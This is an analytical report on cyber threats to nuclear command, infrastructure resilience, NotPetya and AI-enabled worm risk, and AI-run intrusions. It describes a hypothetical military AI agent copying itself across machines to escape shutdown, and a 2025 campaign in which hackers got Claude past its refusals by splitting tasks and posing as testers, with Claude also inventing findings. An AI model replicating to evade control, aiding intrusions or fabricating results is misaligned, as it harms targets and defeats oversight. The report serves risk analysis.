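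Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for disbelieving the displays. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

NORAD removed the missile count from the line check. It also installed a screen so that its staff could see what it was sending to the other posts, which they had been unable to do before. Strategic Air Command had told its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. It now told the officer that, under most conditions, he or she should compare NORAD's data with the sensors' data before alerting them.

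A forger would have removed two of those three clues by sending every command post false data showing the same plausible attack. The remaining clue, that the sensors had reported no attack, would have been much harder to remove. In 1980 the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data straight to all four command posts, so an intruder in NORAD's computers could not have altered those feeds from there. Data from the other radars went through NORAD alone, and an intruder might have falsified it.

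Suppose that each of two independent sensors gives a convincing false alarm on one day in a thousand. Both would do so on the same day only once in a million days, or about once in 2,700 years. The calculation fails if one intruder can falsify both sensors' data, because the two errors then have a common cause. The protection therefore depends on keeping the data separate until it reaches the people who judge it. A network that merges the data into one display would weaken that protection.

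An intruder could also send repeated false alarms until staff stopped believing them. Hart and Goldwater described an "air of confusion" even after officers knew the June data was wrong, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data.

### How close was it?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly at every step. But GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis, and it told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

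The two verdicts are partly compatible, because the senators assessed how close anyone came to a nuclear launch and GAO assessed the steps before a launch.

Political scientist Scott Sagan argued that luck mattered more than officials admitted. Officers might have gone further if the alarms had come during a crisis with Moscow, or while the Soviet Union was testing missiles. William Odom, the White House military aide who had forwarded Brown's account, already doubted that the country should fire on warning. In a 1979 memo published by the National Security Archive (2019), he wrote that the warning systems were "just not good enough". A month before the November alarm, a radar had mistaken a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that Odom got the call at four in the morning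 and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

The date of the best-known story from these years is uncertain. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom rang again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, and Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and the faulty chip that caused it was turning zeros into 2s.

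The Soviet Union had its own false alarm in September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the report false because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had apparently triggered the sensors. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reported that a secret American review later described US-Soviet relations that year as possibly "on a hair trigger". Petrov had less evidence than the Americans had in 1979, because Soviet ground radars could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. If an attacker had forged a report of a thousand missiles, Petrov would not have had his best reason for doubting it.

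### October 2010: 50 missiles out of contact

Early on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost normal contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, one-ninth of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. The five underground launch centres regularly send each missile an electronic query about its condition. A spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the queries had fallen out of step and jammed the line. Crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem.

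Investigators suspected a faulty circuit board in one launch centre. DefenceTalk reported that the same type of part had failed at two other missile centres in the late 1990s. The Air Force sent troops to inspect the silos, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage.

Officials said that backup systems had kept monitoring the missiles and that the president could have fired them throughout. One backup is an aircraft that can send launch commands by radio if the underground centres fail. Even without the aircraft, the United States would have had 400 other land-based missiles, as well as its submarines and bombers. But John Noonan, a former launch officer at the base, called the failure "a big deal". In about 300 day-long shifts, he had lost contact with a single missile "maybe three or four times", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

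The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) reported that Pentagon officials saw no indication of hacking. But the crews could not have known that at first, because a hacker who jammed the same line would have caused much the same silence. Bruce Blair, another former launch officer, argued in *The New York Times* in 2017 that the crews could not have told whether someone else was trying to launch the missiles. He wrote that President Barack Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses and that investigators found some. Their findings are not public, so it is hard to judge how serious the weaknesses were.

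The 2010 failure mainly illustrates the risk of blocked launch orders, although the backups would probably have let an order through. It shows that a fault in one place can cut off contact with 50 missiles. To cause an unauthorised launch, an attacker would also have had to produce valid launch commands, which is far harder.

### Are newer systems more exposed?

Futter argues that digital upgrades make nuclear forces more vulnerable because more code contains more flaws, and more connections give an intruder more ways in. Complex systems are also harder for their operators to understand when something goes wrong. Writing for Chatham House, a London policy institute, in 2018, Beyza Unal and Patricia Lewis warned that engineers had designed many nuclear systems before anyone thought much about cyberattack, and that attackers might get in through suppliers. Even an intrusion that changed nothing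 could leave leaders unsure whether to trust their data.

A study group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, examined similar scenarios that year, including false warnings, cut communications and malicious code planted in components. In a 2020 report for the organisation, Dumbacher and Page Stoutland found that almost nine in ten American nuclear modernisation programmes involved some new digital parts.

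In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, urged it to ensure that nuclear forces could survive an attack by the most capable hackers. Congress now requires a yearly assessment of how well nuclear command would withstand cyberattack. In late 2021 it also ordered an independent "failsafe" review of anything that could lead to unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising nuclear command between 2025 and 2034. As a result, much of the equipment is changing while reviewers are still looking for its weaknesses.

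All of this shows concern, but no publicly documented intrusion has produced a false warning of nuclear attack or interfered with a launch order. Doing either would be difficult for several reasons.

The most sensitive systems are isolated from the internet, which keeps out most attackers, but Stuxnet and the infected flash drive of 2008 both reached isolated systems.

The age of the equipment has also offered some protection. Until 2019 one American system for sending nuclear messages used eight-inch floppy disks, and few hackers would have known how to attack it remotely. But old parts wear out, as the repeated circuit-board failures suggest, and spares become hard to find. Newer equipment would fail less often, but an enemy may find it easier to break into.

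The best protection has been people with independent data and enough time to compare it, and officers had both in 1979 and 1980. A cyberattack could corrupt several data sources so that they were no longer independent, or create confusion that left officers too little time to compare them. AI would help an attacker find software flaws more than it would help them get into an isolated network or learn how a secret system works, unless the designs had already leaked.

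### Pledges to keep humans in control

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on that agreement in government, describes it as a safeguard against handing the decision to machines. Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections, and Russia is not a party to either.

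US law also includes a policy statement, in the defence act for the 2025 financial year, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checking of messages from commanders and the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's order. The Congressional Research Service still described this as the US position in January 2026.

These pledges address a real danger, because a system like Perimeter with even fewer people in it would remove the judgement that ended the alarms of 1979 and 1980. They do less about false information. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. A president could make the final decision personally and still be responding to a false warning from a computer.

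Dumbacher considers inaccurate information the main AI risk to nuclear systems. Most current upgrades replace analogue equipment with digital and do not necessarily add AI, but upgrades to early warning, intelligence and planning probably will. Good training data for early warning is scarce because no mass nuclear attack has ever happened. Deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images) could also mislead leaders during a crisis without anyone accessing a military network.

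In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) defined a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They judged autonomous weapons unlikely to cause one soon. They saw much greater potential for catastrophe in the interaction between AI and nuclear weapons, including attacks on nuclear systems and the use of AI within them.

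### When one satellite serves two kinds of war

The most likely nuclear danger from a cyberattack may come from an attacker who isn't targeting nuclear weapons. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the argument in *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018). Many of the satellites, radars and communications systems that serve nuclear forces also serve conventional ones. For example, the American AEHF satellites carry messages for both, and missile-warning satellites can help defend troops against conventional missiles.

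In a war between the United States and China in which neither side had used nuclear weapons, China might interfere with American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles could get past American defences. American leaders could see this as preparation for a nuclear first strike, because a state planning one would also want to disrupt its enemy's warning systems. They might respond by dispersing nuclear forces or threatening to use them, and Chinese leaders could then see those steps as preparation for an American strike.

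Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning" and describes two further pressures, neither of which requires a mistake about what the enemy intends. A state that fears losing the ability to command its nuclear forces may feel it has to use them early. It may also act early if it fears losing the sensors it needs to limit the damage from an enemy's attack.

Cyberattacks make the problem worse because, as with the Cloud One breach, defenders often cannot tell spying from preparation for sabotage. An intruder who enters a satellite's control network to read its traffic may also be able to switch the satellite off. During a war, officials would have much less time than in peacetime to judge the intruder's purpose, and more to lose from a wrong guess.

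The Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review warned that the United States might consider a nuclear response to a major non-nuclear attack on its nuclear forces, their command or their warning systems. Pentagon officials have also said that an attack on nuclear command would be highly escalatory. Such warnings may deter an enemy who knows which systems serve nuclear forces, but they do little to deter one who attacks a shared system without realizing that nuclear forces rely on it.

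Acton's argument explains how a war could widen but doesn't establish how often that would happen. Leaders would know that a conventional war was under way and might recognize the conventional reason for the attack. They could call the other side, wait, or rely on forces that can survive without satellites. Crisis games offer some evidence about whether they would. Using separate satellites for nuclear messages would make an enemy's intentions easier to read, but it would cost more, and the enemy would know exactly which satellites to attack in a nuclear war.

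## Failures in many systems at once: NotPetya in 2017 and AI-enabled worms

In most of the outages described so far, people could fall back on something that still worked. Suisun City's dispatchers borrowed desks from the county, and Ukraine's army still had landlines when it lost Viasat. An attack that killed a million people would probably have to disable such substitutes too. The risk of such an attack therefore depends heavily on how likely many systems are to fail together, which is very hard to estimate.

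### Ten fallbacks and one shared flaw

Suppose a vital service has ten fallbacks, and each fails one time in ten when people need it. (These numbers are invented.) If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one-tenth to the tenth power, or one in ten billion.

If there is also a one-in-a-hundred chance that all ten share a flaw that disables them together, the chance of total failure rises to about one in a hundred. That is a hundred million times higher than if the fallbacks failed independently. Yet an inspector who tested them one at a time would hardly notice, because each would fail about 11 percent of the time instead of 10.

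When fallbacks share a flaw, adding one without it reduces the risk more than adding many more copies. In this example, an eleventh fallback without the flaw would cut the risk to about one in a thousand, while an eleventh with it would leave the risk almost unchanged.

Real fallbacks are usually somewhere between these two cases. Paper cards share no software with a dispatch computer, but both depend on staff who can get to work. Nearly everything eventually depends on electricity, including the telephone exchanges and fuel pumps that repair crews need. Nobody knows how likely a severe shared flaw is, because such flaws are usually unknown until somebody finds or exploits them. The best evidence about what happens when one is exploited comes from worms, which can carry the same attack to every machine with the flaw.

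### NotPetya and a Ukrainian accounting program

On 27 June 2017, the day before a national holiday, a worm later named NotPetya began destroying data on computers across Ukraine. According to *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), Russian hackers had broken into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that 80 percent of Ukrainian companies used, and customers received the worm through this trusted software. In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military, but Russia denied responsibility.

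Once inside an organisation, the worm spread partly with hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a patch against them in March, but many computers still lacked it. The worm also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network. It encrypted files and damaged the data computers need to start. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not have recovered anything, and the demand was probably a disguise.

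The worm badly disrupted Ukrainian public services. Post office staff tried to shut down their computers, but the worm still infected 70 percent of them. It also infected nearly every Windows machine in one group of hospitals. At Chernobyl, workers went back to measuring radiation by hand. A Ukrainian official said that the worm had wiped a tenth of all the computers in the country and that half of those were beyond recovery.

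The attackers apparently meant to confine the damage to Ukraine. NotPetya spread only between connected networks, but foreign companies had linked their Ukrainian offices to their networks elsewhere. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, and the worm came close to wiping all of the company's data. NotPetya also infected every Windows system in an American hospital network and hit many companies in Russia.

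The worm slowed as it ran out of machines it could reach and as organisations disconnected the rest. Nobody found a kill switch that worked everywhere. On 4 July, Ukrainian police seized servers belonging to M.E.Doc's maker because they feared a second wave.

Maersk's backups came close to all failing at once. The company kept many copies of the directory that controlled who could log in to its network, each serving as a backup for the others. The worm destroyed every copy except one in Ghana, which Halstead and Righetti note had been offline because of a power cut. That copy allowed staff to start rebuilding. Maersk's chairman later said that they had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only 20 percent because employees did so much by hand.

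Other victims also got help from outside the company. The American drug maker Merck, whose production the worm disrupted, borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile. As in the attack on Costa Rica, the help came from a source the attack had not reached.

### What NotPetya cost

People usually put the cost of NotPetya at about 10 billion dollars. Halstead and Righetti looked for the basis of that figure and found only one academic study that explained its method, by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues. Crosignani's team added up the losses of eight non-Ukrainian companies, which came to 1.8 billion dollars. They then compared those companies' customers with similar firms that did not buy from them, and estimated that the customers had lost 7.3 billion dollars in revenue. Together, these losses come to 9.1 billion dollars, or about 12.4 billion in 2026 prices.

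That estimate could be too high, because a sale that one company loses may go to a rival or happen later. It could also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, even though Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections. Adjusting for those omissions raises the estimate to about 17 billion.

A cruder method gives a much lower estimate. Ukraine's finance minister said the attack had cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output, or about $560 million. Dividing that by an estimated 500,000 infected computers, then adjusting for how rich each affected country was, gives a worldwide loss of $2.6 billion. The number of infected computers came from one anonymous security expert, and the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

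Even 17 billion dollars is only about a sixth of the minimum financial loss that Saeri and colleagues counted as a catastrophe. If the finance minister's estimate was roughly right, the worm also cost Ukraine a smaller share of its economy than Costa Rica lost to the attacks there, according to the World Bank study. The Ukrainian state kept working and fighting. No public account firmly attributes a death to NotPetya, though deaths from delayed care would be hard to trace.

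### Why damaging worms became rare

In a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti examined how much more damage worms might do if AI made them easier to build. They started from a dataset of 17 major worms released between 1998 and 2023. Most appeared before 2006, and lone hackers probably wrote many of them. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000, infected about 50 million computers and took an estimated two person-weeks to write.

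Software companies then made such attacks much harder. Email filters blocked most malicious messages, and Microsoft changed Windows so more computers received patches by default, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5 to 90 percent. The dataset includes only two worms after 2008, NotPetya and WannaCry, both from 2017. North Korean hackers released WannaCry in May of that year.

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in roughly seven hours. A researcher then registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting files, which largely stopped it. Its victims included English hospitals. Saira Ghafur and colleagues found that the infected hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day during the attack, but they detected no difference in deaths.

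WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability) developed by the NSA. A group called the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. WannaCry followed four weeks later, and NotPetya came in June. The researchers treat the leak as a natural experiment. Nobody had released a worm of this kind for years, and then two appeared within eleven weeks of attackers getting much better tools.

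They call such a tool an "elite exploit". It needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run any code remotely, gives at least administrator-level control of the machine, and works on more than 10 million systems. They argue that making one is much harder than the rest of building a worm. The NSA's analysts reportedly spent nearly a year on EternalBlue, whereas criminals sell file-encrypting software for around $1,000.

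Still, anyone could use EternalBlue after it leaked, and no lone hacker is known to have built a worm as destructive as NotPetya with it before most people had installed the patch. Either the rest of the work was harder than it looks, or those with the skill did not want to do it. AI that could write exploits but gave little help with the other steps might therefore add less risk than the leak suggests.

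### Who could release a worm, and who would

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes. For each class they estimate the chance that its members could build a damaging worm within a year, and the chance that at least one of them would release it if able to. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance of an attack from that class, which they call p. The chance of at least one attack from any class is then

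1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

and multiplying that by the damage from an attack gives the expected loss. They also asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how willing each class would be.

| Attacker | Able now (researchers' range) | Willing if able: researchers | Median expert | Median forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
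| Hobbyists | About 0% | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Lone professional hackers | About 0% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | 0.1–5% | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 5–60% | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 90–100% | 3% | 35% | 5% |

The researchers estimate that the attackers most willing to release a worm cannot build one, and that most attackers who can build one have reasons not to release it. AI would matter most if it enabled the willing attackers to build worms.

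The model's estimate depends heavily on how willing attackers are assumed to be. Using the midpoint of each range in the table and the researchers' own figures for willingness, the model gives about a 4 percent chance of an attack each year. If only the willingness figures are replaced with the median expert's, the chance rises to about 46 percent. This is not the experts' forecast, because it leaves out their estimates of ability. Two attacks since 2009 imply a chance of about 13 percent a year, but two events are too few to show which estimate is closer.

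To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers imagined a study at the end of 2025 in which AI enabled a quarter of lone professional hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. They assumed that anyone could download the model and run it without safeguards. On those assumptions, the expected damage from the first major worm rose by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

On this assumption, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41 percent, 3.5 times as high as without the new ability. The median forecaster put it at 15 percent, a threefold increase. Both groups also estimated the total yearly damage from worms, but the researchers found their figures without any new AI ability implausibly far above the historical average.

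Only eight experts took part in the first round and four in the second, and some of them had commented on drafts of the report, so the estimates are best read as rough guesses at scale. The estimates also predate Anthropic's model Mythos, which was much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert expected lone hackers to gain this kind of help in about 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in about 2029. The researchers now consider both dates conservative. When they wrote, Anthropic had not reported any single exploit with all four features of an elite one, but they could not rule out that an unrestricted Mythos-level model would give lone hackers that much help.

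The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that releasing such a model only behind safeguards, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start, would reduce the risk, though respondents disagreed widely about how much. Several doubted that four months would be long enough to find and fix the important flaws.

### How much damage a worm could do

WannaCry and NotPetya could have been much worse. WannaCry infections were doubling about every 1.2 hours before the researcher stopped the worm. If they had kept doubling and no computer had been patched, WannaCry would have reached all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable machines in about 13 more hours. At the same cost per machine, the damage would have been nearly $4 trillion.

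Halstead and Righetti reject that number for good reasons. A worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect and as defenders disconnect their computers. Damage also grows more slowly than infections, because a company may have to stop work once a tenth of its computers fail, and losing the rest does less additional harm. An attacker could give defenders less time to react by having the worm spread quietly before it damages anything, but such a worm would be harder to write.

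The insurance market Lloyd's of London had earlier described three scenarios in which a worm encrypts about 30 million to 73 million computers and causes losses of $85 billion to $193 billion. The GovAI researchers took about $150 billion as a rough upper limit for losses from a worm today and $10 billion as a rough lower limit. The upper figure would exceed Saeri's financial threshold, but it is less than 0.2 percent of the world's annual output.

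Differences between systems would limit a worm's spread. Only about a fifth of the world's computers were vulnerable to WannaCry, and Microsoft knew of no infections on Windows 10, then its newest version. Modern security programs can also detect when one machine suddenly starts contacting thousands of others, so they may catch a worm that exploits an unknown flaw. But the CrowdStrike failure showed that many systems can fail together because they run the same security program.

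Installing patches is often the slowest part of the defence. The researchers think users install 90 percent of patches for widely used software within two weeks to three months. AI can help attackers find flaws and defenders write patches, but it has less effect on how soon a hospital restarts its computers to install them. The researchers therefore expect better AI to increase the danger for the first few weeks or months. After that, developers can use the same tools to remove flaws before new software goes on sale, which may help defenders.

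These estimates cover only economic losses, not deaths, and they leave out damage to physical equipment and worms that change their own code after release. A worm that wiped 70 million office computers would be a very expensive disaster, but it would kill a million people only if losing those computers also stopped water, power or food for a long time. Dubber and Lazar fear something closer to that outcome.

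### An agent that copies itself

Dubber and Lazar argue that a military AI agent could cause a catastrophe if a state lost control of it and it spread beyond one machine, where a single copy would be easy to switch off. The agent might copy itself because it found that this helped it finish its mission, or its designers might have built in that ability so that it could survive an enemy's defences. It could also divide its model among machines in several countries and keep spare pieces, so that the remaining machines could keep running it and replace whatever the defenders removed.

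Such an agent might persist for years if it was active only occasionally. Dubber and Lazar suggest that removing it completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. They acknowledge that splitting a model across distant machines makes it slow and requires a lot of bandwidth, but they think a rich state could solve these engineering problems within a few years.

The computing problem looks more serious. A model with a trillion parameters occupies about 500 gigabytes in compressed form. Sending one copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 11 hours, whereas sending NotPetya, at a few hundred kilobytes, takes a small fraction of a second. A single copy of the model would fill the working memory of more than 30 ordinary laptops and would run very slowly on them. The agent would run much better in data centres, but there are far fewer data centres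 than laptops, and their owners have a financial reason to notice when someone else is using their expensive chips.

A smaller model would avoid some of these limits, and small models keep improving. An agent could also stay in a few data centres and send out simple worms that it had written. It would then face fewer obstacles than an agent that had to copy its whole model everywhere. Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that AI agents are too fragile to work alone by citing WannaCry and NotPetya as evidence that even unintelligent code can spread worldwide. But those worms spread so fast partly because they were tiny, so the comparison also counts against the idea of a self-copying model.

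They have a stronger reply on detection. In several large thefts, hackers moved hundreds of gigabytes out of companies before anyone noticed, and the agent could install its full model only on neglected machines with spare capacity. The long delay before the US Air Force found the Cloud One intruders also supports them. But unlike a thief, who can leave once the files are out, an agent has to keep using power and processors. An agent that rarely acts is hard to find, but keeping a country's electricity off would give defenders plenty of evidence to study.

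The variety of control systems in power stations and waterworks is a bigger obstacle to mass harm, because an attacker has to learn each system well enough to break it. Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate of $1 billion to $2 billion for the Stuxnet operation, which included building copies of the Iranian centrifuges to test the worm on. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies after months inside their networks. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored supply within about six hours.

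AI could make it much easier to learn an unfamiliar control system, and an attacker's task is also easier when utilities buy the same equipment. If the hackers had destroyed large transformers, which can take many months to replace, crews could not have restored power just by closing the breakers. Dubber and Lazar's scenario would be most dangerous under these conditions. It would require an agent that could physically damage many different plants at about the same time, and nobody has demonstrated one.

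Their claim about motive is plausible but incomplete. States want to be able to threaten one another's infrastructure, and the discovery of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon in American networks suggests that some are preparing to. But a threat works best when the state making it can also call off the attack, so a weapon that escapes control is poorly suited to coercion. NotPetya damaged Russian companies, and Halstead and Righetti know of no destructive worm that Russia has released since. An enemy must also know about a "cyber dead hand" to be deterred by it, but one that knows too much can look for the flaws the weapon relies on and patch them.

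None of this would stop a frightened government from deploying an agent too early, and accidents can happen without anyone intending harm. But a rogue agent that merely survived would be a lasting nuisance. It would cause a catastrophe only if its goals kept leading it to do widespread harm, faster than people could repair the damage or switch to manual control.

Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty would prevent this, because a state cannot prove what its cyberweapons do without showing the enemy how to block them. They recommend that governments keep such agents away from proxy groups, divide critical networks into separate parts, and maintain manual controls and paper records. They acknowledge that much of this advice is old. It would also limit the damage from an ordinary worm or a faulty update, so it makes sense even if a rogue agent is unlikely.

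### Six days in November 2026

Many American systems failed within a few days in November 2026, apparently without an attack. Microsoft's email and Teams services went down on Thursday 12 November, and a communications failure stopped flights nationwide on Friday. On Monday, customers of several large banks reported trouble, and United Airlines then had its own outage, according to *Are The Communications, Travel, and Banking Outages Really a Coincidence?* (Roginsky, 2026). Apple's services and the NSA's classified internal network had failed by Tuesday.

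The air traffic failure was the most disruptive. It affected 17 control centres, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Outages Test System Resilience as Officials Reject Coordinated Attack* (2026). The White House blamed separate failures during patching and upgrades. According to Semblen's *String of US Tech Outages Hits Airlines, Banks*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" linking the Microsoft, aviation and banking failures to one another or to hackers. Grech noted in *Six Days in November* (2026) that every organisation that had published a cause blamed an internal one.

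Many people suspected an attack anyway. Sellers (2026), in *FAA, NSA, Banks, Apple Pay, Outages*, counted about eight major failures in six days and asked how likely that was by chance. The answer depends almost entirely on how many organisations' failures would have been included in the count. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each organisation has a newsworthy failure once every two years, independently of the others. With 100 organisations, eight or more failures in a six-day period would happen about once in 6,500 years, but with 500, three or four times a year.

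The failures may not have been fully independent, even if nobody caused them on purpose. If AI tools are finding flaws faster, many organisations will rush to install patches at the same time, and some patches will break things. Sexton (2026), in *More Outages Today, Still No Evidence of Cyberattacks*, also connected the outages with AI's effect on software updates. Rushed patching would be a weak common cause, since it would make failures more likely to happen close together but each organisation could still undo its own update.

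People coped because they still had alternatives. An office without email could use the telephone, and a stranded passenger could pay for a hotel with a card from another bank. In Vermont, which lost its dispatch software that week, 911 calls still got through. A long failure of electricity or telecommunications would have taken away most of these alternatives at once.

The outages did cause suspicion. Political Wire's *Cascade of Outages Triggers Conspiracy Theories* (2026) quoted a *Wall Street Journal* report that some of President Trump's allies were frustrated with the government's response. During a crisis with a foreign power, leaders could mistake a cluster of accidental outages like this one for the start of an attack, and that mistake could do more harm than the outages themselves.

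### Recovering when there are no neighbours

CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, by visiting fellow Andrew Faulhaber, starts from an imagined attack in 2030 that cuts off electricity, banking, flights and telephones across the United States. In this scenario, hospitals are running on backup power that will soon run out, and officials do not know who is responsible. Faulhaber mainly proposes ways for the government and private companies to organise their response.

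In a national cyber emergency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the civilian response, but it has no clear power to give orders to other departments. Faulhaber wants a stronger lead agency and a physical operations centre where its staff would work beside officials from the military, the FBI, the energy department and state governments, so that they could still talk in person if an attack disrupted digital communications. Costa Rica's experience supports the case for stronger leadership, because unclear handovers and unshared warnings slowed its response.

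Government officials cannot restart a power station themselves, though. Private companies own most American infrastructure, and the law seldom requires them to cooperate with the government. Faulhaber therefore also proposes more joint exercises, free sharing of information about threats, and public money for companies that build AI to detect attacks. These measures would help most before an attack or in its first hours, but would do little for a town that has had no running water for two weeks.

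To prepare for longer outages, the Pentagon is developing a requirement that every major base in the continental United States plan for 90 days without the electricity grid, according to Lin (2026), in *Pentagon orders bases to plan for 90 days without the grid*. News reports in October 2026 described this as an order, but the requirement was still being developed. It would also cover water, fuel and communications. The plan is part of a programme called FORTRESS, which also calls for reserves of spare parts and medical supplies, and for at least two suppliers of anything critical.

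Small nuclear reactors, large batteries and local grids that can disconnect from the national one would give bases power when the civilian grid fails. As in the example of the ten fallbacks, the benefit comes from using different systems. It would be smaller if every base bought the same reactor with the same control software, because one flaw could then shut down all the reactors.

Civilians have much less protection. In the same month, the British government advised households to keep enough food, water and cash for three days, and American officials give similar advice. Three days of supplies would have been more than enough for the Ukrainian power cut of 2015, but not for an attack that destroyed equipment. A base that could run for 90 days would still need staff, most of whom have families who rely on civilian shops and hospitals.

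The programme will be slow and expensive. In August the Army announced up to 2.2 billion dollars for reactors at five bases. At that price, equipping the roughly 500 bases under review would cost about 220 billion dollars, although many would need less and later reactors might be cheaper. A senior official said fully meeting the goal could take decades, so most bases will depend for years on the same grid as the towns around them.

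## Intrusions run largely by AI, 2025 to 2026

Most of the attacks described so far took skilled people weeks or months to prepare, and few people have the skill. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026), a paper for RAND, that this shortage is one of three limits that have kept cyberattacks from having larger effects. He calls most known attacks tactical, meaning that they served a limited purpose, such as stealing plans or cutting one network on one morning. Theorists, journalists and American officials have long expected strategic attacks, which would have broad and lasting effects, but these have rarely happened.

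### Why cyberattacks have stayed tactical

Attackers have trouble predicting what an attack will do. The attack on Viasat also hit a German wind-turbine company, and NotPetya damaged companies in Russia. A commander who can't tell whether a power station will be down for an hour or a month may prefer to use a missile. States also protect their hacking tools with complex secrecy rules, so the officers planning an operation may not know what their own hackers can do. A large, sophisticated attack also needs many experts at once.

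Sulmeyer thinks the shortage of experts has been the most important limit, and the one AI will mainly relieve. A country can train only so many good hackers a year, but it can run as many copies of a capable agent as its chips allow. The other limits look harder for AI to relieve. Officials choose the secrecy rules, and easier hacking doesn't change them. An agent might better predict an attack's effects by studying a stolen network plan or rehearsing on a copy of the target, but it would still have to guess how quickly staff would notice and whether somebody could close a breaker by hand.

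Not every attacker faces all three limits. Criminals have no secrecy rules to work around, and thieves need to predict very little, because they succeed once they have copied the files. A theft run by AI can therefore show that expertise has become easier to obtain, but it is weak evidence that anyone could keep a dispatch centre or an army's network down for a chosen week.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

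In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, a tool that lets its model Claude write and run software. Over the next ten days the company banned the accounts involved, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. On 13 November it disclosed the campaign and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China denies carrying out such attacks.

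The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude scouted the networks, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data by value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers split it into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they were testing a client's defences.

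Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, gives the same figure. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, allowed Claude to use stolen passwords to go deeper into the targets' systems, and decided which data to take.

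If people do 20 percent of the work, the same team can attempt five times as much as before, and if they do 10 percent, ten times as much. This assumes that human hours were the main limit and that checking the agent's work takes no extra time. In this case checking did take time, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

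In a spying campaign like this one, such an error wastes a few minutes. It would matter much more in a cyberattack timed to support a military advance, because an army that wrongly believed the enemy's radios were off could lose a battle. Errors like this would make the effects of a strategic attack even harder to predict.

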